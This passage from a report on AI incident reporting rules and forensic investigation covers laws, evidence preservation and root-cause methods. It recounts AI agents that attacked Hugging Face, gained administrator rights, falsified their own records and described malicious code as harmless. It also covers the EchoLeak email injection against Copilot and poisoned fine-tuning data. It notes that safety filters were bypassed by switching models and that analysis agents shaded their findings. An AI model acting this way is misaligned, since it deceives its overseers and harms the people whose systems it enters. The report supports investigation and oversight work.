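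The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes this more specific. Signing it is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply. Commitment 9 repeats the limits of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control.

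Signatories also commit to investigating the causes and effects of a serious incident. Their analysis should cover the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced those outputs, and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. It should also include relevant data on near misses from their monitoring. They update their report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. As written, these requirements are more demanding than Article 73, although the company still investigates itself.

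### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

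Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the four events that qualify. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

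The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The definition excludes some events that most people would consider serious. If a chatbot gave wrong medical advice during ordinary use and someone died as a result, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model and the death toll was far below the catastrophic level.

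New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of a safety incident but allows developers only 72 hours to report one. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to much greater harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Neither state expressly requires the developer or the authority to investigate why an incident happened.

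### Cars and aircraft

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, has collected reports of automated driving crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The third amendment took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers and operators named in the order must report crashes on public roads if the automation was in use within 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. For vehicles that drive themselves without a person supervising, they must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes that cause more than $1,000 in damage.

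The order does not require a company to explain a crash. The agency publishes data from the reports. It may open a defect investigation after receiving a report, but it does not have to.

Aviation law links reporting and investigation much more closely. Under 49 CFR Part 830, a US federal regulation, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records, and file a written report within ten days. A separate statute requires the Board to investigate civil aircraft accidents.

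Part 830 also requires operators to report certain events even if nobody was hurt. These include an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, and some cases in which the crew had to follow an automatic collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. The Board can choose whether to investigate these events.

### Four events tested against the definitions

The table applies the rules to four invented events, assuming that the European rules on high-risk systems are already in force. The answers are inferences from the wording, and no court has ruled on them.

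| Event | OECD term | EU Article 73 | EU code | California and New York | Other rule that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system wrongly denies one person a disability benefit | Probably an incident | Uncertain; likelier if many people are affected | Uncertain, and only if the system runs on a covered model | No | None likely |
| An agent deletes a customer's database | Probably an incident | Probably not | Uncertain | No | EU data protection law, within 72 hours, if it held personal data |
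| An automated car brakes just in time | Hazard | No | No | No | Standing General Order: no, because there was no crash |
| A model under test enters another company's systems | Hazard, or an incident if it did harm | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days, unless the model is exempt as unreleased | Only if it deceived its developer and materially raised catastrophic risk | Cybersecurity rules that bind the company it entered |

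Whether the benefit denial must be reported depends on which law the system broke. Benefit rules are mostly national, so a simple miscalculation may not breach any EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination probably would, but under the Commission's draft it would have to occur on a large scale to be reportable. The draft's own example of indirect causation is a single wrongly refused loan, which is hard to call large-scale. If the claimant became seriously ill because she lost the money, her case could qualify as harm to health even if she were the only person affected.

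A provider that receives one complaint therefore can't tell whether it has a reportable incident until it knows how many others the fault affected. To find out, it would have to run a small investigation, checking a sample of similar decisions.

It is unclear whether the deleted database counts as property, because the AI Act does not define the term. The European Commission counts the permanent loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible, but only when judging a disruption of critical infrastructure. An ordinary company's sales records would not qualify on that basis. Article 73 probably wouldn't apply anyway, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. EU data protection law is the most likely to require a report, since it treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, but it exempts breaches from reporting if they are unlikely to put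 people at risk.

The car is the clearest case because its sudden stop caused no crash. If the stop had made the vehicle behind hit something, the order would probably have required a report, since it covers crashes to which an automated vehicle contributed by braking. By contrast, an airline crew that narrowly avoided a collision after an automatic warning might have had to report it immediately.

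The model under test is the hardest case. An intrusion into another company's systems looks like the cyberattack that the EU code describes. But the European Commission's text of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model is exempt. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, which suggests that the duties can begin before release.

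OpenAI filed a serious incident report after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, but commentators disagree on whether the EU AI Act required it to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, published on a training company's website, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future breaches may not be.

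In California, a developer's duty to report an intrusion by its own model depends on whether the model deceived the developer. If the model found an open network connection and used it, it deceived nobody, and the developer has nothing to report. If it falsified its logs to hide the intrusion, the deception clause might apply. The clause has an exception for evaluations, but it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

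### Should near misses count?

Most of these definitions require harm that has already happened, or at least a completed breach of the law. A few of the EU's terms also cover potential harm. A widespread infringement includes conduct that is likely to cause harm, but the European Commission would require a report only if the event is also a serious incident. The Commission would also let a provider judge the severity of an infrastructure disruption by what it might lead to, such as an imminent threat to life, but the disruption itself must have happened.

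One argument for a narrow threshold is that authorities have limited staff. Suppose a regulator receives 200 serious incident reports a year, and AI systems have between 10 and 300 near misses for every serious incident. Requiring reports of near misses too would add 2,000 to 60,000 reports a year. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, but a small office could easily overlook important reports among that many.

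Companies also worry about legal exposure. A report that an AI system caused an injury could help the injured person's lawyers, and a report of a near miss could help a later victim show that the company knew about the danger. If the law required companies to disclose every near miss, some might avoid recording them. Well-meaning companies might report trivial events to be safe, since they can be penalized for reporting too little but usually not for reporting too much.

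The Commission's draft describes the reporting duty as partly an early warning system, which is a reason to include near misses. Under a rule based on harm, the first warning may come only after someone has died. A warning that late can still protect other people if the same fault exists elsewhere. Many companies also use the same models, so an action that a safeguard stopped at one company may succeed at another that lacks the safeguard.

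A harm threshold also makes reporting depend on luck and on a finding about what caused the harm. It is often easier to establish whether a model entered someone else's network than whether a patient would have recovered with a different diagnosis.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected devices and software to report severe security incidents, in some cases before any harm occurs. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that these include incidents that could impair a product's ability to protect important data or functions, even if they have not done so. According to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026), manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. They need not report a vulnerability that they patch before anyone exploits it.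 The rules are too new for anyone to know whether authorities can handle the volume of reports.

Aviation's reporting rules seem the best existing ones to copy. Part 830 lists particular near misses that an operator can recognise quickly, rather than imposing a general duty to report anything that might have ended badly. A list for AI agents could include entering an outside system without permission, disabling monitoring, and attempting an irreversible deletion that a person had to stop. But a fixed list leaves out failures nobody foresaw, so the authority would have to update it as agents gain new abilities.

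## Preserving the evidence and reconstructing what happened

Reports to an authority and internal post-mortems both require records of the event, and some of those records disappear within seconds. The reviewer therefore starts by copying whatever still exists, then lists the sources, puts the events in order, checks how much of the activity the records cover, and states what is missing.

### Freezing the evidence

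When the shop's bookkeeper reports that refunds have doubled, it is safer to withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds before trying to fix it. This stops the losses and leaves everything else as it was. The shop can then switch off any automatic deletion of logs and copy the policy, memory and settings before making repairs. An engineer might naturally start with the repairs, but rewriting the policy text, clearing the agent's memory and restarting it would destroy much of what a reviewer needs.

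In ordinary computer forensics, investigators follow an *order of volatility*, collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a version for AI systems with nine layers, ordered from the shortest-lived to the most durable.

| Layer | What it holds | Prospects after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip memory | The model's internal state while it computes an answer | Almost none without special preparation |
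| 2. Context window | The full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved data | Lost with the request unless software logged it |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests to tools and their replies | Only if someone was capturing it at the time |
| 4. Host memory | The running state of the agent's software | Possible in principle, but tools are poor |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled them | Usually good, if the logs exist |
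| 6. Retrieval store | Documents the agent can look up | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7. Saved traces and agent memory | Past tool calls and what the agent stored about earlier tasks | Good if the software recorded them |
| 8. Model weights | The trained model | Good, but only for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data | The data and process that produced the model | Good, but usually only for the developer |

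By the time a review opens, the first three layers are gone unless software was already recording them. Most of what investigators can preserve therefore depends on what someone chose to log months earlier.

The order is only a rough guide. If the refund agent rewrites its memory after every ticket and the shop keeps its logs for a month, the shop should copy the memory first, even though it is lower on the list.

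A copy is more useful if others can check that nobody has altered it. The usual method is to compute a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file, and to note who has handled the copy since. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a prototype for agents that exchange messages, extends this to whole incidents by linking the relevant records and signing the result, so an investigator can detect whether anyone has inserted, deleted, changed or reordered a record. The prototype does not include the secure storage that a company would also need, and no such scheme can correct a record that was false when the system wrote it.

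### Which records to collect

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. The table applies these categories to the refund agent.

| Category | Records | What they could settle in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, customer messages, retrieved data, chain of thought, responses, tool calls, and the inputs and outputs of filters, all with timestamps | Whether the agent received the rule about signatures and the delivery record |
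| System documentation and access | Exact model and prompt versions, sampling settings such as temperature and random seed, change logs, and a way to run the same version again | Whether anything changed shortly before the first wrong refund |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, instructions, permissions, results and errors, and its state before and after the agent used it | Whether the payment tool could have refused, and who gave the agent access to it |

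*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends saving the agent's reasoning but considers its context, meaning all the text available to the model at the time, even more relevant. An attacker's instructions may appear in the context only briefly, so a copy made the next day can look harmless. The proposal also calls for reporting how much freedom the agent actually had, since an agent that waits for approval of each payment can do less damage than one that works unsupervised.

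Some of the context comes from outside the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a web page that diverted an agent may change or disappear before the investigator looks for it. It's better to save the page as the agent received it than to save a link.

A chain of thought is usually better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the model produced it before acting. But it does not always reflect the process that led to the action, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes. If the refund agent wrote "no signature on file" and then issued a refund, the reviewer should check what the database returned.

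The framework's list includes little about the people around the agent. A reviewer also needs the monitor alerts, including those that staff dismissed, and the approvals and messages that staff sent at the time. An approval is hard to interpret without a copy of what the approver saw. For example, a manager who approved 14 refunds from a summary may never have seen that the customers had signed for the parcels.

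In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* could not establish from public information whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures might need different remedies, and an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

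An agent leaves traces even without purpose-built logs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, by reading its code and comparing the system's state at different stages of its work. They sort the recoverable traces into five groups, which cover the agent's context, configuration, execution, exchanges with the model, and scheduling. Scheduling is easy to overlook, but an agent may act because of a timer set days earlier, and a reviewer who looks only for a user's request won't find the cause.

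### What different investigators can reach

Few investigators can obtain all of these records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- *White-box* access includes the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. Usually only the developer has this.
- *Grey-box* access covers the deployed system, including prompts, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. A company that rents its model is typically in this position.
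- *Black-box* access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator often starts with no more than this.

They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, malicious text in a prompt, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool.

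| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | The behaviour is linked to tampered examples in the fine-tuning data | High |
| Advice firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but it could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

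These findings are consistent with one another. The firm can rule out some explanations but cannot see the training data. The regulator has to experiment on a substitute model, and the provider has updated the original by the time the regulator investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. There is no standard way to provide one yet.

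The confidence levels need some qualification. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in the answer, so its "high confidence" would be less reassuring if it had blamed the firm's documents. An investigator with little access can still be sure of some things. If the firm saved the transcript, the regulator can be confident that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product, even without knowing why. A report should therefore give a confidence level for each claim rather than one for the whole investigation.

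The case is invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on a set of real investigations. The case also separates the levels more neatly than real incidents do. For example, Hugging Face did not run the agents that attacked it in July 2026, but it had more than a black-box view of them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a technical timeline in which the company describes recovering about 17,600 actions from the attackers' logs on a code sandbox and matching them with logs from its own platform. From these it could work out which commands ran and when. The agents' chains of thought were in transcripts held by OpenAI, so studying the agents' reasoning required OpenAI's cooperation.

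### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI cooperated in this way with researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its methods in unusual detail, including what went wrong.

Their first source was a copy of a storage area that the agents had used as an unauthorised message board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a prefix the agents used for messages. Most of those 1.2 million were fragments of files that the agents had split up to share. Once reassembled, they amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files, so counting each entry separately would have overstated the communication about seventeenfold. An OpenAI researcher helped them check that the other 18.8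 million entries did not look like deliberate messages.

The second source was a set of transcripts with full chains of thought. OpenAI supplied about 80 at first and about 285 in total. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that mainly finds activity resembling what the searchers already know about.

To measure the gap in the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to its author in the transcripts. They judged 15 to be about the attack, but could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them, which suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

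OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search for any agent in the relevant tests that had used the board during the incident. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, and brought the total to about 1,300. Investigators learned only from this larger set that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records. They also needed it to follow the largest joint projects from start to finish.

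The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for steps where an agent saw the time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between by assuming each step took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60, they would date step 50 to 10:05.

They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most of these tests covered stretches where close neighbours made the estimate easy. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes. The timeline is accurate enough to establish the day a project began,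 but a claim that one agent acted a minute before another would need separate evidence.

With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators repeated the tracing test on 100 new, randomly chosen messages. For 93, they found the exact action that produced the message. For another six, they could identify the agent but not the action. In several of these cases, the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased that part of the record. They could not trace the last message.

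Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. If 99 messages in a sample of 100 have a known author, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95%. For the share of exact actions captured in the transcripts, the plausible range is roughly 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the activity lost to resets at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with these figures.

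The test starts from messages on one board, so it cannot reveal agents that never posted there. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, including through an outside file-sharing service, but they believe these channels carried a small minority of the relevant traffic.

OpenAI also copied the board late, on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw failed attempts at deletion but no successful ones. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly, but they cannot rule it out. A copy made on 14 July would have reduced this uncertainty.

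Agents falsified records in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but subtler falsification would be harder to detect.

A reviewer should therefore compare a transcript with records that the agent cannot write to. In the Hugging Face case, a reviewer could use the victim's platform logs. The shop could use its bank statements, which show what the agent paid out even if its transcript is wrong.

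### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than thirty years to finish them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 in computing credits.

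For each of twelve behaviours, such as trying to deceive people, the model went through every transcript, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then examined the top-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up their findings. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

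The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. Anyone who read only such summaries would get too favourable a picture.

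GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced the risk of missing a lie by having an unrelated model repeat part of the work, though that model would have made its own mistakes.

Errors of this kind affect some results more than others. Anyone with the data could repeat the text search that produced the 1,196 transcripts and get the same number. But the widely reported figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of the twelve sweeps and depends on what the model counted as taking part. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but only three to six were genuine. The sweep for falsified records missed several cases the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably somewhat above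 7%.

Investigators who use a model to search transcripts can estimate how many cases it misses by planting known examples in the data. If the model finds 16 of 20 planted cases, or 80%, then 96 real findings would suggest a true total of around 120. Real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this estimate could be too low. Having people read a random sample of transcripts before they see the model's summaries would also show how the summaries are biased.

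Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. But they say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available, which is hard to dispute given the amount of text.

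Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company also used AI, running analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the leading models' safety guardrails blocked its first attempts because the analysis involved malware, so the company switched to GLM, a model with openly available weights. Similar filters hampered the METR and Redwood investigators until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should check in advance that its chosen model can be used to analyze malicious material.

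### How long to keep the records

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that when a company makes an insurance claim without surviving logs, the insurer's claims adjuster has little evidence beyond the company's own account.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The refund agent's errors came to light after 16 days, so with 30-day retention the shop would still have the logs of the first wrong refund, but only two weeks to secure them. After the 60-day failure in Wu's study, 30-day logs would no longer have shown how it began.

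The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and that companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed this duty, among others.

Storing transcripts costs a small company little. If the shop's agent handles 250 requests a day and each transcript takes up 80 kilobytes, six months of transcripts come to less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Storage costs much more for a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, each producing millions of tokens.

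Privacy is the stronger objection. The shop's transcripts contain names, addresses and payment details, and customers sometimes mention that they missed a delivery because they were in hospital. Keeping more of this data gives a thief more to steal. EU data protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and a vague possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping everything.

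*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. It suggests longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases through a user's account. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators on request. The shop could keep full transcripts for 90 days, then delete the customers' messages but keep the tool calls, timestamps and version numbers for a year or two. Those records would still show when the wrong refunds began and which model issued them.

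Some suppliers also agree to store nothing by default for approved customers. This protects confidential data, but it may make a thorough investigation impossible, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* favours strict limits on who qualifies. A customer with such an agreement can still keep its own copy of the prompts it sends, the responses it receives and the tool calls it carries out.

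## Working out why it happened

Suppose the shop kept its records, and they show that the agent had the signature rule in its instructions, looked up the delivery record, and issued the refund anyway. The bookkeeper now knows why refunds doubled, but the reviewer still doesn't know why the agent broke the rule or how to prevent it from happening again.

### Why "the model made a mistake" is not a cause

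"The model made a mistake" describes what happened but doesn't explain it. The same model correctly refused most claims on signed-for parcels, so its fallibility alone can't explain why it paid these. A cause has to be something that made a difference to the outcome. It should also suggest a remedy, and the only remedy this description suggests is buying a better model.

Reporting forms can encourage this kind of answer. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template includes questions about what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, but leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework covers more at the start, including whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

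### The five whys

The simplest method for finding causes is the *five whys*, which comes from Toyota's factories. The team asks why the problem happened, then asks why that answer is true, and continues for about five rounds. The shop's version might go like this:

1. Why did refunds double? The agent refunded parcels that customers had signed for.
2. Why did it refund them? It did not apply the rule about signatures.
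3. Why not? The sentence containing the rule is ambiguous.
4. Why is it ambiguous? A manager wrote it for experienced staff, who already knew what it meant.
5. Why did nobody notice the problem? The shop never tested the policy text on the agent before launch.

This takes half an hour and finds a real weakness. But a payments engineer might answer the second question by pointing out that the payment tool accepted the request, and her chain would end with the tool's design. If each of the five questions has two plausible answers, there are 32 possible chains, and the team follows only one. The team's chain doesn't address why the losses continued for sixteen days. Each answer is also a guess until someone checks it against the records.

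### A fault tree

A *fault tree* shows several possible explanations at once. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the US Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to the conditions that could produce it. An AND gate means all the conditions below it are necessary, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

For the shop, the top event is the payment of a forbidden refund. It requires the agent to request the refund AND the payment tool to accept it. The agent might request it because of the ambiguous policy, OR its memory of earlier refunds, OR a missing delivery record. This gives three combinations, each enough to cause a loss, and all include the payment tool's lack of a signature check.

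The tree can also show how many wrong refunds each repair would prevent. Suppose the shop receives 80 claims a day for parcels that customers signed for. The policy's wording leads to a wrong request in 3% of them, the agent's memory in 2.5%, and a missing record in 0.5%. If these causes are independent, the agent makes a wrong request with probability 1 − (0.97 × 0.975 × 0.995), or about 6%. The tool accepts every request, so the shop pays about five wrong refunds a day. Perfect wording would roughly halve that number. A signature check that caught 95% of wrong requests would reduce it to about one every four days.

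In practice, a reviewer rarely has such percentages, and the causes may not be independent. If the agent stores each wrong refund in its memory as a success, one error makes the next more likely, and a standard fault tree cannot represent that loop. The tree also contains only the causes the analyst thought of. Sidhu and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius, who used language models to suggest possible causes from AI incident reports. This could add causes to the tree, but someone would still have to check each suggestion against evidence that public reports usually lack.

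### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents happen even though every component works as designed. She treats safety as a problem of control in her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Software, staff and managers all act to keep a process within limits, and each depends on feedback about what the process is doing. An accident happens when their combined controls fail to enforce a limit.

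CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her procedure for applying this model to an accident. Investigators identify the loss and the limit that should have prevented it, then map who controlled what. For each controller, they ask why its actions seemed reasonable given the feedback it had. They then look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommend changes. Applied to the shop, CAST might find the following:

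| Controller | What it should control | Feedback it received | Why the control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Which claims to pay | Delivery records, but no error after a wrong refund | It stored wrong refunds as successes |
| Payment tool | Which payments leave the shop | The amount and the account number | It had no access to delivery records |
| Engineer | What the payment tool accepts | Error rates and server health | She thought the model enforced the policy |
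| Operations manager | The policy and the agent's work | The number of resolved tickets | He thought the payment software enforced the policy |
| Bookkeeper | Total refunds | Periodic accounts | The totals arrived after most of the losses |

The engineer and the manager each believed that the other's part of the system enforced the rule. Neither the five whys nor the fault tree revealed this misunderstanding, which probably affects other rules too. CAST also explains the sixteen days, because it shows that nobody who saw the refunds daily had any sign that they were wrong.

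CAST takes longer, though, and requires interviews with everyone on the map. It doesn't estimate how much each weakness contributed, and almost anything in a company can end up on the diagram, so the list of recommendations can grow very long. For a loss of $4,800, a one-page version like this table is probably enough.

### Whether there is a root cause

The wrong refunds required both a bad request and a tool that accepted it, so calling either one *the* root cause is partly arbitrary. Reviewers who trace causes backwards often stop at something they know how to fix, or at a person who is absent from the review. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is fundamentally wrong to attribute an accident in a complex system to a root cause, because accidents need several contributors and none is sufficient alone.

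The usual reply is that a review must still choose what to fix. The shop has limited time, and a signature check in the payment tool would block all three routes to a wrong refund, so it makes sense to build that check first. But the other factors still matter. Reviewers can avoid most of this dispute by listing every contributing factor in the report, then explaining separately which ones the organisation will fix. If the report names only a root cause, readers could easily overlook the slow checks on refund totals.

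### Causes in and around the agent

Unlike these methods, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists what tends to go wrong with an AI agent, drawing on methods for studying human error. *System factors* come from the agent's development and stay the same wherever people use it. *Contextual factors* belong to a particular task or environment. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handled the task, grouped by four stages from observation to action.

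| Category | Factor | What it might mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback | Raters preferred agreeable answers, so the model tends to grant requests |
| System | Learning method | Training on customer service weakened the model's ability to follow rules |
| System | System prompt | The developer's standing instructions state the signature rule ambiguously |
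| System | Scaffolding (the code around the model) | The code cut off the end of a long policy |
| Contextual | Task definition | An instruction to resolve tickets quickly conflicted with the policy |
| Contextual | Tools | The payment tool allowed refunds that the agent had no authority to give |
| Contextual | Information | The delivery database returned an incomplete record |
| Cognitive | Observation | The agent overlooked the signature |
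| Cognitive | Understanding | The agent treated a signed-for parcel as lost |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | The agent put the customer's request above the policy |
| Cognitive | Action execution | The agent decided to refuse but called the refund tool |

In the framework, "cognitive error" is a label for observable behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person. These errors are closest to the incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so a reviewer who finds that the agent overlooked the signature still has to ask why. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. If the shop's delivery database had a similar limit, the wrong refunds would cluster at busy times, which the reviewer could check.

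Some factors fit more than one category. The signature rule could belong to the system prompt or the task definition, and the paper advises using whichever category helps identify a remedy. A more serious problem is that the three categories barely cover the organisation. They have no obvious place for the misunderstanding between the engineer and the manager, so the framework works better alongside CAST than as a replacement for it.

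### Testing a cause by replay

All of these methods produce hypotheses. A reviewer can test one with a *counterfactual replay*, which means running the system again with one condition changed to see whether the failure still occurs. For the refund agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the situation just before a wrong refund, including the model version, policy, memory and database replies. Replace the payment tool with a dummy that records requests without paying them.
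2. Run the agent many times without changing anything, to measure how often it fails.
3. Change one condition, such as the policy's wording, and run it the same number of times.
4. Compare the two failure rates.

Suppose the agent pays the refund in 12 of 200 unchanged runs, or 6%. The true rate is then probably between 3% and 10%. The reviewer adds an instruction to quote the signature field before paying, and the agent pays in none of another 200 runs. If the instruction made no difference, the chance that all 12 failures would fall in the first 200 runs would be about 1 in 5,000, so the instruction almost certainly helps.

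The fault may remain even after 200 runs without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. With 80 similar claims a day, the shop could still pay about one wrong refund a day.

Partial causes are harder to detect. In the fault tree, better wording would cut the failure rate only from 6% to 3%, or from about 12 failures in 200 runs to about 6. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The reviewer would need about 750 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

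Rare failures take even more runs to observe. If the agent fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. That chance is 18% for 200 runs and reaches 95% at about 3,000.

A reviewer who tests many changes will also find some that appear to help only because of luck. If she tests ten useless changes, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 40%. She should therefore repeat any promising result with new runs.

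Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a test of this kind. In April 2026, the company added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming agent, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic then withdrew the instruction. Detecting effects this small takes many runs. For example, distinguishing an agent that passes 80% of tests from one that passes 77% takes about 2,900 independent runs of each, although comparing both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

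### When a replay fails

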